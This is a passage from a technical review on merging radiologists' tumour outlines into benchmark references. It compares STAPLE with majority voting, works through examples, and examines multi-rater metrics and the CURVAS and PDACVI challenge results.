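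### How STAPLE estimates the truth and the readers together

A vote gives every reader equal weight. If one reader is much more careful than the others, that reader's marks should probably count for more, but measuring care requires the true outline, which nobody has. The STAPLE algorithm estimates both at once. Warfield, Zou and Wells named the method in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (2004), after publishing an earlier version in *Validation of Image Segmentation and Expert Quality with an Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* (2002).

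The algorithm assumes that every voxel has a hidden true label, tumour or not tumour. Each reader has an unknown sensitivity, s, which is the probability that the reader marks a voxel that is tumour, and an unknown specificity, c, which is the probability that the reader leaves out a voxel that is not. Both may differ between readers, but the model assumes that the readers' errors are independent given the true label. The prior, π, is the probability that a voxel is tumour before considering the readers' marks. The original version sets it to the average share of the image that the readers marked.

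STAPLE then alternates between two updates. The first takes the current sensitivities and specificities as correct and calculates, for each voxel, the probability W that it is tumour:

log [W / (1 − W)] = log [π / (1 − π)] + Σ log [s / (1 − c)] + Σ log [(1 − s) / c]

The first sum is over the readers who marked the voxel, and the second is over those who did not. Each reader therefore raises or lowers the log-odds by an amount that depends on how reliable they seem to be.

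The second update takes these probabilities as correct and grades each reader against them:

s = (sum of W over the voxels the reader marked) / (sum of W over all voxels)

c = (sum of 1 − W over the voxels the reader left out) / (sum of 1 − W over all voxels)

The new grades go back into the first update, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing. Warfield and colleagues usually started by assuming that all the readers were equally good, with high but imperfect sensitivity and specificity, which amounts to starting from the plain average of the outlines.

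### One voxel worked through

Suppose a voxel has a prior of 0.1, so its prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Reader A, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, marked the voxel. Readers B and C, each with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, did not.

A's mark multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. B and C each multiply them by 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.316. The result is

1/9 × 95 × 0.316 × 0.316 = 1.05

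In logarithms, the same calculation is −2.197 + 4.554 − 1.153 − 1.153 = 0.051. Odds of 1.05 correspond to a probability of 1.05 / 2.05 = 0.51, so with a cut-off of 0.5, STAPLE keeps a voxel that a majority vote would drop by two to one. B and C each miss 30% of the tumour, so a voxel they leave unmarked is only weak evidence of healthy tissue, while A hardly ever marks healthy tissue. Of the eight ways three readers can mark a voxel, this is the only one where STAPLE and the vote differ with these grades.

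The decision was close, since a prior of 0.09 would have lowered the probability to 0.48. The cut-off matters too, because ITK, an open-source library for medical images, returns STAPLE's result as a probability for each voxel, and the user has to turn that into an outline. Some studies set the cut-off well above the obvious 0.5. Wahid, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites*, merged outlines from a contouring challenge called C3RO, and the published version gives the cut-off as 0.95. *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999. Either cut-off would have excluded the voxel above, so "STAPLE consensus" doesn't fully describe a reference unless the cut-off is given.

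The early evidence for STAPLE came from small demonstrations. In one, a single expert outlined part of the same prostate five times. STAPLE kept the voxels that appeared in at least three outlines, and some that appeared in only two if those two were among the better ones. As Warfield and colleagues point out, no simple voting rule could produce that result, but this doesn't show that it was closer to the real prostate. In another demonstration, one artificial reader traced a square perfectly, a second drew it ten columns too far left, and a third drew it ten columns too far right. STAPLE recovered the square and rated the perfect reader highest. A majority vote would also have recovered the square, because every pixel in it lies inside at least one of the shifted copies.

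### When STAPLE is a vote with a lower bar

The average map gives the fraction of readers who marked each voxel. A majority vote keeps the voxels where this fraction exceeds 0.5. Van Leemput and Sabuncu (2014) showed in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* that STAPLE often just applies a different cut-off to the same map, so its elaborate grading of readers has almost no effect on the outline.

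Their argument starts from the log-odds formula. Each reader adds one fixed amount for marking a voxel and another for leaving it out. If those amounts are similar for all readers, the sum depends only on how many readers marked the voxel, and the log-odds become roughly a straight line:

log-odds ≈ slope × (fraction of readers who marked the voxel) + offset

The slope and offset are the same everywhere in the image, so STAPLE keeps every voxel marked by more than a certain fraction of readers, regardless of which readers marked it. This happens when there are many readers, because their individual differences average out. It also happens with few readers if they all agree on large regions of the image, because those regions dominate the estimates of reader performance and make the readers look alike. Most tumour scans are in the second situation, because nearly all of the image is background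 that nobody marked.

Van Leemput and Sabuncu tested the prediction on ten brain structures. They warped hand-drawn outlines from other people's MRI scans to fit each new scan, so the outlines did not come from several readers marking the same image. With 5, 15 and 37 outlines, ordinary STAPLE matched a thresholded average map with Dice scores of 0.99 to 1.00. The best-matching cut-off was 0.30 with five outlines, 0.17 with 15 and 0.14 with 37, so a voxel was included if it fell inside two of five outlines, about three of 15, or five or six of 37. As more outlines are added, the result moves closer to their union.

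The large background makes it easier for a voxel to count as tumour. Suppose the scan in the worked example had five times as much background and nobody marked any of the extra tissue. The prior odds would fall from 1/9 to 1/45, but each reader's rate of false marks, 1 − c, would also fall to a fifth, so each mark would count five times as much. The first mark would cancel the drop in the prior odds, and every further mark would be a net gain. If the sensitivities stayed the same, the probability for a voxel that B and C marked but A did not would rise from 0.52 to 0.85, even though no reader had changed an outline.

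### A simulated test with small objects

*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (Renjie He, 2026) compares STAPLE with voting on artificial images where the true outline is known. Each image measures 128 by 128 pixels and contains a bright ellipse or disc. The program simulates a reader's outline by growing or shrinking the true shape by a random amount, then randomly flipping individual pixels at rates set by that reader's sensitivity and specificity.

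STAPLE's output matched a thresholded average of the simulated readers' outlines with a Dice score of only 0.925 for five readers, 0.984 for seven, and at least 0.995 for ten or more. With three readers the match was perfect, but at a threshold of 0.167. A mark from one reader in three exceeds that threshold, so STAPLE had returned the union of the three outlines.

STAPLE did much worse than majority voting on small objects. With five readers and an object that filled 29% of the image, STAPLE scored 0.911 against the truth and majority voting scored 0.932. When the object filled 5%, STAPLE scored 0.281 and voting scored 0.841. At 0.5%, the scores were 0.046 and 0.556.

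In He's explanation, a small object provides too few pixels to estimate sensitivity well, and the poor estimate makes STAPLE less likely to label pixels as foreground. This leaves even fewer pixels for the next estimate, until almost everything becomes background. However, the scores look more like the opposite error, too much foreground. If STAPLE found the whole object and added stray pixels, a score of 0.281 would require stray pixels over about 25% of the image. The same calculation gives roughly 20% to 25% for all five object sizes below a tenth of the image. Five readers who each wrongly mark a random 5% of the background would together mark 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of it. STAPLE therefore more likely drifted to the union of the readers' outlines, much as Van Leemput and Sabuncu's analysis predicts.

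This affects how far the result carries over to radiologists. People don't mark healthy tissue at random, and the union of five careful outlines is somewhat larger than the tumour but doesn't include an extra quarter of the scan. A drop to 0.281 is therefore unlikely with hand-drawn outlines. A more realistic worry is that the reference will be too large because it is close to the union. He also acknowledges that the two-dimensional simulations need confirmation on real three-dimensional scans.

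STAPLE gives each reader one sensitivity and one specificity for the whole image, although a radiologist may be reliable in only part of it. In another experiment, three of six simulated readers were good on the left half of the image and the other three on the right; voting scored 0.789 and STAPLE 0.504.

### Making STAPLE behave better

Cropping is the simplest remedy. A tumour of 1,080 voxels fills about 0.003% of a CT scan with 140 slices of 512 by 512 voxels, the size of the breast scan in C3RO. It fills about 10% of a box measuring 22 voxels on each side. He advises against STAPLE for anything that fills less than 10% of the image, and a tight crop can satisfy that rule. But the size of the box affects the result, so organisers should set the margin in advance and report it.

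Leaving out the voxels on which all readers agree goes further, because it removes the background altogether. In the brain experiment, this raised the average cut-off from 0.30 to 0.41 with five outlines and from 0.14 to 0.44 with 37. But the remaining voxels are split about evenly between tumour and background, so a solution with every label swapped and every reader worse than chance may fit as well as the right one. Van Leemput and Sabuncu found that with 15 or 37 outlines the swapped solution was the best-fitting one in more than 20% of cases, and that ordinary STAPLE gave sensible outlines only because it had failed to find it. Adding a mild assumption that readers do better than chance solved the problem.

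A third precaution is to run STAPLE from several starting points, because its alternating updates can settle on a suboptimal solution. In the brain experiment with five outlines, restarting from a grid of 100 starting points found a better fit in 23% of cases, even assuming that readers were better than chance. He reports a much higher failure rate of 95%, but this figure should be interpreted cautiously. It is exactly 19 out of 20 for every number of readers, which is what results when 20 runs all end with clearly different fits and only the best counts as a success. The runs also started from different priors, which alone could explain some of the differences. The spread in the outlines is more informative. The best and worst runs differed by 0.54 in Dice score with five readers, but by only 0.03 with ten.

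These precautions can work against each other, because leaving out the agreed voxels and then choosing the best-fitting of many runs can easily produce the swapped solution. Anyone who does both should include the assumption that readers perform better than chance, and check that the estimated sensitivities and specificities are plausible.

With all this in place and many readers, STAPLE gives a result close to a majority vote. With few readers it can differ from a vote, but its grades for the readers then rest on little data, and with only two it can't determine which is right when they disagree. He recommends majority voting as the default for up to ten readers. That seems sensible for most tumour benchmarks, which rarely have more than a handful of readers, though voting needs at least three in practice.

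### STAPLE and voting on real outlines

STAPLE and the majority vote can give different references on real data. In *IMA++*, Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025) assembled 17,684 outlines of skin lesions on close-up photographs, drawn by 16 people using three tools. For the 2,394 images with more than one outline, they computed both a STAPLE consensus and a majority vote. The mean Dice score between the two was 0.861 (standard deviation 0.172). Pairs of individual outlines averaged 0.781, so the two merging methods differed by well over half as much as the individual outlines did.

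This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that STAPLE will match the average map at some cut-off, not necessarily 0.5. The dataset is also an unusual test, because 2,130 of the 2,394 images have exactly two outlines. With two outlines, every disagreement is a tie, so the only possible thresholded maps are the intersection and the union. The Dice score between these maps equals that between the original outlines, because the sizes of the intersection and the union add up to the sizes of the two outlines. The 0.861 may therefore reflect how the software settled ties as much as it reflects the statistics behind STAPLE.

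In 23 of the collection's images, at least two outlines do not overlap at all. No merging rule can settle this disagreement. For two such outlines, a strict vote is empty, and the union contains two separate lesions, at least one of which an annotator considers healthy skin.

### How many non-experts can stand in for experts

Expert time is expensive, so it would help to know whether merged outlines from less specialised doctors could replace an expert consensus. C3RO (Contouring Collaborative for Consensus in Radiation Oncology) tested this on five CT scans, each from a patient with a different kind of cancer. In all, 221 people drew outlines. The organisers counted someone as an expert if they had helped to write national guidelines or had a strong research record for that cancer. Wahid and colleagues note that most of the "non-experts" were practising radiation oncologists. For the main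 throat tumour, 14 experts and 59 non-experts drew outlines.

The organisers merged the experts' outlines of each structure with STAPLE. They repeatedly drew random groups of non-experts, merged each group's outlines in the same way and compared the result with the expert consensus. The target was the typical Dice score between two individual experts. The smallest group that reached this score had two to four members for structures in the breast scan, three for those in the gastrointestinal scan, and three to five for those in the sarcoma, head and neck, and gynaecological scans.

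That pass mark is easier to reach than it sounds, because merged outlines agree with each other more than single outlines do. In the running example, two readers score 0.922 against each other, while the majority votes of two separate groups of three score 0.939, even though the individual readers draw no better. The C3RO result shows that a few generalists can together come about as close to the expert consensus as one expert comes to another, but not that the generalists are as good as experts. With only one patient for each cancer, it also gives little evidence of how the number would vary between tumours.

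Adding more non-experts sometimes made the merged outline worse. For the throat tumour, agreement with the experts peaked at 0.87 and fell to 0.80 when all the non-experts were included. For the high-risk zone around it, which radiotherapy should also cover, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.64. The organisers attributed this to disagreement among non-experts about ambiguous structures, and noticed that the merged non-expert outline of the high-risk zone covered a larger area than the experts' outline. STAPLE may also be partly responsible, because whole CT scans have a large background, which makes its output drift towards the union of the outlines as readers are added. The data are public, so anyone could merge the same outlines by majority vote to see how much of the decline is due to the algorithm.

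### Errors that every reader shares

Adding more readers or weighting them better can't correct a mistake that they all make. In *Estimating the Ground Truth from Multiple Individual Segmentations Incorporating Prior Pattern Analysis*, Li, Aldridge and colleagues examined outlines of 50 skin lesions by eight dermatologists. The dermatologists either traced the edge closely or drew outside it, and hardly ever inside, so every way of averaging their outlines makes the lesion too large. On artificial outlines with the same pattern, the majority vote had an error of 3.8% and STAPLE had an error of 3.7%. Both combined outlines contained the whole lesion plus some healthy skin.

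Li and colleagues reduced the error to 2.2% by favouring the readers who followed the edge in fine detail. That works if detailed outlines are more accurate, as they were by design in the artificial data. STAPLE has no such outside information and can only estimate each reader's accuracy from how well they agree with the group.

Umeh, Pytlarz and colleagues refine this kind of weighting in *Turning Noise into Signal*. Six readers produced eight outlines for each patient with brain metastases, and an algorithm gave more weight to outlines with small errors relative to a STAPLE consensus. In a leave-one-out test on 75 cases, the new consensus had a mean Dice score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for STAPLE. The gain is small, and such weighting favours outlines that agree with the others, so if only one radiologist spots a metastasis, the algorithm will treat the correct outline as the outlier.

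### Discussion and senior adjudication

Unlike a merging algorithm, people can ask why two outlines differ. In a consensus meeting, the readers look at the scan together and agree on one outline. In adjudication, a senior reader settles the disagreements, either for every scan or, as in the breast CT study described earlier, only for scans where agreement falls below a set level. The second approach saves the senior reader time, but it misses any scan on which both readers made the same mistake.

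Discussion is most useful for deciding whether something is tumour, because readers can bring in earlier scans, other types of image or a biopsy result. It also helps when readers disagree about what the outline should contain. In the rectal cancer study, the radiologists split four to four over whether to include an abscess. A vote would have had no majority, and any cut-off would have imposed one interpretation without anyone having considered the choice.

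With adjudication, the reference may become the senior reader's opinion, much as with an index annotator, but look like a consensus. Seeing earlier outlines can also influence an adjudicator, as it seems to have influenced the oncologists in the rectal cancer study. An adjudicator could note the lesions on the unmarked scan before opening the readers' outlines. Meetings have a similar problem if juniors defer to the most senior person. They are also hard to reproduce, whereas anyone can rerun a majority vote and get the same outline.

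For a new benchmark with three or more readers, it is reasonable to have people decide which lesions are present and what the outline should include, then use a majority vote to set the exact position of the edge. The organisers should save each reader's outline before any discussion, because the separate outlines can't be recovered from a merged one. Abhishek and colleagues published all the individual skin-lesion outlines alongside both consensus versions, so others can build a different reference from them.

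## Scoring against all the outlines instead of one

Organisers who have saved every reader's outline can score a model against all of them instead of merging them. Some methods need only the model's outline, while others use its probability map, in which the network gives each voxel a number between 0 and 1. Applying a cut-off to the map, usually 0.5, produces the outline.

### Averaging the score over readers

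The simplest method is to compute the Dice score against each reader's outline and take the mean. In the running example, a model that marks all 1,200 voxels averages 0.947, and one that marks only the core averages 0.851. The lowest and highest scores are also worth reporting, since a mean of 0.80 could come from 1.00 against one reader and 0.60 against another.

The mean score across readers still favours a particular outline, which is more generous on tumours where readers disagree more. Suppose a prediction and a reader's outline share S voxels and their sizes add up to T voxels, so the score is 2S/T. Adding a voxel that the reader marks with probability p changes the score to about 2(S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher whenever p is greater than S/T, or half the current score. If readers agree well enough that a score of 0.9 is possible, this gives a threshold of 0.45, so the best outline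 is close to a majority vote. If the best possible score is only 0.5, a model scores higher by marking every voxel that more than a quarter of readers would include.

### Scoring against the share of readers

Organisers can also compare a probability map directly with the average map of the readers' outlines. Soft Dice extends the usual formula to fractions:

soft Dice = 2 Σ xy / (Σ x + Σ y)

Here x is the model's probability for a voxel, y is the share of readers who marked it, and the sums run over all voxels. *Dice Semimetric Losses* (Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues, 2023) points out a flaw in this formula. For a voxel that half the readers marked, the formula gives the best score to a prediction of 1, not 0.5.

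The running example shows the effect. With many readers, the average map is 1 in the core and 0.7 in the border. A model that predicts exactly those values gets 1,992 / 2,160 = 0.922, while a model that is certain about the whole border gets 2,160 / 2,280 = 0.947. Wang and colleagues propose two replacements, designed for training models but usable as scores. One is

(Σ x + Σ y − Σ |x − y|) / (Σ x + Σ y)

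which gives the accurate map 1.0 and the overconfident one 0.947.

Another solution is to turn both maps into outlines at several cut-offs, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and average the Dice scores. With three readers and a model that supplies only an outline, this threshold-averaged Dice score is the mean of the model's scores against the union, the majority vote and the intersection.

Li, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *QUBIQ*, used this measure for competitions in 2020 and 2021, which 24 teams entered. The competitions were forerunners of the challenges described below. They aimed to compare the uncertainty that algorithms report with that of human annotators (QUBIQ2021, *Challenge background*). The tasks covered the prostate, kidney, brain and pancreas. In 2021 the top-ranked team scored 0.969 on one prostate task but 0.272 on pancreatic lesions, where no team scored above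 0.330.

Only one of QUBIQ's three sets of brain-tumour labels was the original reference from BraTS. The organisers made the other two by merging the outputs of five programs in two different ways. Those two probably resemble each other, so a majority vote would often match them. On one of the brain-tumour tasks, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on the majority vote and on the average map. Training on the vote gave a higher Dice score against the vote (0.586 versus 0.524) but a lower threshold-averaged score (0.387 versus 0.551).

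### Leaving out the disputed voxels

Organisers can also score a model only where all readers agree. A false positive is then a voxel that the model marks but no reader does, and a false negative is one that every reader marks but the model misses. This is useful for counting only the mistakes that contradict every reader's outline.

The test gets easier with more readers. In the running example, the model that marks only the core scores 0.921 with three readers, because all three happen to agree on many border voxels. With ten readers, who agree on hardly any, it scores 0.993. One careless reader can also remove a large region from the test.

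### Does a predicted 0.7 mean seven readers in ten?

A model is well calibrated if, among the voxels to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out to be marked. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts voxels into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p_b − r_b|

Bin b holds n_b of the n voxels, p_b is their mean predicted probability, and r_b is the fraction that the reader marked.

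Suppose a model is certain that all 400 border voxels are tumour, but readers mark only 70% of them. The gap of 0.3 amounts to 120 voxels, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.100 over the 1,200 voxels of the core and border. The same gap gives an ECE of 0.011 in a box of 22 voxels on each side, and practically zero over a whole CT scan. Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TwinTrack* when they rescaled a pancreatic tumour model's probabilities to match the share of readers who marked each voxel as tumour. A plot of predicted against actual shares improved clearly, but the ECE fell only from 0.0156 to 0.0147, because easy background voxels dominate it.

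A low ECE also doesn't show that a model can find the tumour. Readers mark about 10% of the voxels in that box, so a model that predicts 0.10 everywhere has an ECE of almost zero, even though its predictions don't distinguish tumour from the surrounding tissue.

Averaging the ECE over readers, as both challenges below do, can also favour an overconfident model. Suppose two of three readers include the whole border and the third leaves it out. A prediction of 0.67 matches the average map, but its gaps from the three readers are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, a mean of 0.44. A prediction of 1 has gaps of 0, 0 and 1, so it scores better, with a mean of 0.33.

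Statisticians avoid such problems by using strictly proper scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines these as scores that a forecaster can maximise on average only by reporting the true probabilities. The mean squared difference between the prediction and each reader's mark has this property, except that lower values are better. For a voxel that 70% of readers mark, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a prediction of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30.

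### Comparing volumes

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a distribution with a single value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy

F(y) is the probability that the quantity is at most y, x is the single value, and the bracket equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The score has the same unit as the quantity. Gneiting notes that it reduces to the absolute error when the distribution is a single point.

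Weather forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score to compare a predicted distribution with what happened. The two challenges below instead fit a normal distribution to the readers' volumes and compare it with one predicted volume, the sum of the model's probabilities. Lower scores are better. If three readers measure 16, 20 and 24 cm³, the distribution has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. A model that predicts 20 cm³ scores 0.93 cm³, and one that predicts 26 scores 3.98. If the readers had measured 19, 20 and 21, the same two predictions would have scored 0.23 and 5.44. The 6 cm³ error is therefore penalised less when readers disagree more, but a model gains nothing by predicting how much they disagree.

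*On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation* (2021) examined how calibration relates to volume error on brain tumours and strokes. *CARE* (2025) states the resulting bound, which is that the error in volume, averaged over all voxels, can't exceed the calibration error (ECE). This bound can be loose in practice, since in a region ten times the size of the tumour, an ECE of 0.01 still allows an error of 10% of the tumour's volume.

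A probability map alone can't show how uncertain the tumour's volume is, because that depends on how errors in different voxels are correlated, as *Towards safe deep learning* (2018) explains. In a tumour with 400 border voxels, if readers decide on each of those voxels independently, their volumes have a standard deviation of about 9 voxels. If each reader includes either the whole border or none of it, the standard deviation is 183 voxels. The average map is the same in both cases.

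### Comparing whole sets of outlines

Some models can produce several different outlines for one scan, as several readers would. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018) compares the two sets with the generalised energy distance:

D² = 2 E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

S and S′ are outlines drawn at random from the model, Y and Y′ are outlines from the readers, d is one minus the Jaccard index, and E means the average. The distance is zero when the model's outlines have the same distribution as the readers'.

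Suppose half the readers draw the 800 core voxels and half draw all 1,200. The distance between the two outlines is 1 − 800/1,200 = 0.33, so two random readers differ by 0.17 on average. A model that always draws the larger outline has D² = 2 × 0.17 − 0 − 0.17 = 0.17. A model that draws each outline half the time has D² = 0, although its outlines are on average no closer to a random reader's than the first model's are.

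The measure can reward variety even when predictions are poor. A model that always marks the same patch of healthy tissue gets 2 − 0 − 0.17 = 1.83, but one that marks a different patch each time gets a better (lower) score of 2 − 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. *Improving Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Annotated Medical Image Segmentation with Normalizing Flows* (2021) warns of this and adds a second measure, which pairs each predicted outline with one reader's outline and averages the overlap of the pairs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) reports a similar matched Dice score.

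### CURVAS: seven teams and three readers

*Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) reports on a 2024 competition. Its organisers collected 90 CT scans at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. Three radiologists outlined the pancreas, kidneys and liver by correcting drafts from an automatic program. The targets were organs rather than tumours, and the shared drafts probably made the three outlines more alike. The test set had 60 scans. The published breakdown accounts for only 85 of the 90 scans collected.

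The organisers divided each scan into voxels that all three radiologists assigned to an organ, voxels that all three left out, and a disputed region. They computed the Dice score only on the voxels where all three agreed. They calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) against each radiologist's outline and averaged the results, and they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to assess volume.

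| Team | Dice score | Place by Dice | Place by calibration | Place by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedIG | 0.946 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PrAEcision | 0.933 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| DLAI | 0.927 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| BreizhSeg | 0.926 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| BCNAIM | 0.905 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| PredictED | 0.858 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| CAI4CAI | 0.850 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The order changed, with BreizhSeg rising from fourth to first on calibration and BCNAIM from fifth to second on volume. But the three teams the organisers rated best overall, MedIG, PrAEcision and BreizhSeg, did not differ significantly on any measure, so BreizhSeg's first place may be partly due to chance.

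The organisers conclude that better calibration goes with better segmentation. The table loosely supports this, with a rank correlation of about 0.68 between the Dice and calibration rankings. Across individual scans, however, they found no strong relationship, because the ECE stayed close to zero whatever the Dice score.

Four of the algorithms gave small non-zero probabilities to the entire scan, a fault that showed up in the volume measure but would not show up in the Dice score. A probability of 0.001 in each of 37 million voxels adds 37,000 voxels to the predicted volume, even though none of those voxels would appear in the outline.

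### PDACVI: pancreatic tumours and the vessels beside them

The successor to CURVAS dealt with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer. Surgery is the only potential cure, and whether surgeons can operate depends largely on how far the tumour has grown around nearby blood vessels. In *Assessing Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Vascular Invasion*, Riera-Marín, Sikha and colleagues (2026) took 125 CT scans that already had one expert outline and asked four more radiologists to outline each tumour. They told the radiologists that a tumour was present but did not show them the existing outline. In 16 scans, at least one radiologist still found nothing to outline. The organisers dropped those scans, so the benchmark leaves out the most serious kind of disagreement. They used 64 of the remaining 109 scans for testing.

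They scored six methods using the Dice score against a STAPLE consensus, the threshold-averaged Dice score, the ECE and the CRPS. They also measured the angle of each of five vessels' circumference that the tumour touches, using each reader's outline and the model's map at several cut-offs. They then calculated how far the model's angles would have to shift, on average, to match the readers'.

A small disagreement about a tumour's edge can make a large difference to the measured angle of contact with a vein. If one reader draws a straight edge that just touches a round vein 10 mm across, and a second reader draws it 1 mm further into the vein, the second outline covers 74° of the vein's circumference.

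| Method | Dice against STAPLE | Threshold-averaged Dice | Place by calibration | Place by volume | Mean place over five vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreizhSeg | 0.710 | 0.640 | 1 | 4 | 4.2 |
| MIC DKFZ | 0.662 | 0.596 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| ROISeg | 0.593 | 0.553 | 5 | 1 | 4.8 |
| CorpuSeg | 0.589 | 0.580 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| TwinTrack | 0.558 | 0.569 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| OrdSTAPLE | 0.541 | 0.487 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |

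BreizhSeg had the best overlap and calibration but did poorly on the vessels. TwinTrack, fifth on the ordinary Dice score, came first on four of the five vessels and won the challenge. Its win depends on the weighting, because five of the nine rankings the organisers averaged were for vessels. If overlap, calibration, volume and vessels had counted equally, TwinTrack and BreizhSeg would have almost tied, with mean places of 2.48 and 2.55. Most differences between pairs of methods on the vessels were not statistically significant.

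The organisers then looked separately at patients for whom the readers' mean Dice score with one another was below 0.30. BreizhSeg's score fell to 0.283 and MIC DKFZ's to 0.235, while OrdSTAPLE, the organisers' own entry, moved from last place to first. The organisers suggest that modelling disagreement explicitly, as OrdSTAPLE does, makes a method more robust. But its lead was tiny. When the published scores are ranked on all nine measures, OrdSTAPLE's mean place is 2.7 and MIC DKFZ's is 2.8, even though MIC DKFZ's overlap was less than half of OrdSTAPLE's. MIC DKFZ ranked so high because its vessel errors were very low, including zero for one artery. A model that draws too little tumour to touch a vessel gets a perfect score for that vessel whenever the readers' outlines don't touch it either.

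Kirscher and colleagues, who built TwinTrack, also tested adjusting its probabilities to different targets. Matching the average of five readers gave a threshold-averaged Dice score of 0.569, compared with 0.553 for no adjustment and 0.300 for matching one reader. A fourth version, which matched each reader separately and averaged the results, scored 0.307. That is odd, because averaging five such adjustments should give a result close to matching the readers' average. Something besides the choice of target probably contributed to the low scores, so they are weak evidence against using a single reader.

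### What five readers cost, and how little they pin down

All these measures need several outlines for each test scan. PDACVI's test set needed 320 outlines for 64 scans, and the same number could have covered 320 scans with one outline each. TwinTrack's threshold-averaged score has a 95% margin of about 0.07 on the 64 scans, which 320 scans would have narrowed to about 0.03. But the more precise score would have compared TwinTrack with only one reader per scan, with no way to tell how much of the gap from a perfect score came from that reader's habits. Training can use fewer outlines per scan. TwinTrack was trained on scans with one outline each, and five outlines were used only for the 40 scans that set its probabilities.

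A handful of readers gives a poor estimate of a distribution. With three readers, the true standard deviation of the volumes could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one, and with five, from 0.6 to 2.9 times. The energy distance is also biased if the calculation draws readers with replacement. With four readers, a quarter of the pairs then compare an outline with itself, which makes the readers look more alike than they are. In the running example, a perfect model would score about 0.036 instead of zero.

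These errors matter less when comparing models than when judging one alone. The term for disagreement between readers is the same for every model, so it can't change their ranking. Chance differences on individual scans partly average out over a test set, but habits that the readers share do not.

It is also hard to say what a score means for a patient. *Bayesian approaches for Quantifying Clinicians' Variability in Medical Image Quantification* (2022) argues that neither an outline nor its uncertainty has much clinical meaning in itself, and recommends studying the measurements doctors take from the outline. PDACVI does this with vessel angles, and the CRPS does it with volumes in cubic centimetres. These measures are noisier or cruder than a Dice score, but a surgeon can understand their units. The angles still come from radiologists' outlines, and the organisers had no surgical or microscopic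 findings to check them against.

### Disagreement as information or as error

If the readers' outlines differ because of mistakes, a model that matches the spread of those outlines will also match the mistakes. Kirscher and colleagues regard disagreement about pancreatic tumours as a sign of real ambiguity in the scan, but *QU-BraTS* (2021), a report on a brain tumour competition, argues that differences between readers can reflect institutional habits and so do not directly measure the true uncertainty.

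Outlines of a single scan can differ both because radiologists work differently and because the image is ambiguous. For *Leveraging Epistemic Uncertainty to Improve Tumour Segmentation in Breast MRI*, Joshi, Osuala and colleagues had six radiologists outline two breast tumours. The radiologists differed in care, with some tracing the edge closely and others loosely. They also differed in convention, since only some included the dead tissue at a tumour's centre. The second tumour was scattered through the breast, and they disagreed about how much of the region to include, which looks more like real ambiguity. A good model should reproduce only the disagreement that comes from real ambiguity, but every measure in this section treats all three kinds alike.

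Radiologists often still disagree about lung nodules after a second look, which suggests that much of their disagreement is more than oversight. Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021), in *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, used a public collection in which four radiologists read each scan, saw one another's anonymous marks and could then revise their own. After this review, in the image patches where at least one radiologist had marked a lesion, half of the outlines on average were blank.

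The models in that study could also predict where radiologists would disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, their median uncertainty was below 0.1 for pixels on which the radiologists agreed and above 0.7 for pixels on which they disagreed. No model could predict random slips from a new image, so something visible in the scan must cause much of the disagreement. It could be an ambiguous boundary, or a clear feature that radiologists treat according to different conventions, such as a dead tumour centre. When Czolbe and colleagues used the uncertainty to choose which images to label next, the models learned more slowly than with random choices, partly because the most uncertain lung images were the ones on which the experts contradicted each other.

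Before scoring, organisers can reduce errors in the outlines by giving radiologists written instructions and letting them correct obvious mistakes in their own outlines without seeing anyone else's. Having each radiologist outline the same scans again then shows how much of the remaining variation comes from individual inconsistency, which a model need not reproduce.

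## How far scores and rankings move when only the reference changes

Researchers can measure how much the reference matters on real tumours by scoring the same model predictions against each available outline. The reference spread is the gap between a prediction's best and worst scores. Pandilova and colleagues measured it for cancers of the upper throat, using outlines drawn by different radiologists and on different types of MRI.

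### Three outlines of one tumour

An MRI examination usually consists of several sequences, which are separate scans whose settings bring out different tissue. The dataset covers 277 patients from one institution in China. Each patient had a T1-weighted sequence, a T2-weighted sequence, and a second T1-weighted sequence after an injection of contrast agent. The radiologists outlined the tumour separately on each sequence. For 30 patients, two radiologists did this independently.

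Pandilova and colleagues trained their models with nnU-Net, a program that configures a segmentation network to suit a given dataset. They trained each of the three main models on one sequence and the first radiologist's outlines on it. None of the 30 double-read patients were among the 135 training patients. They then tested the models on 102 held-out patients.

The same predictions from the model for plain T1 scans had a median Dice score of 0.726 against the outlines drawn on those scans, 0.685 against the T2 outlines and 0.673 against the contrast outlines.

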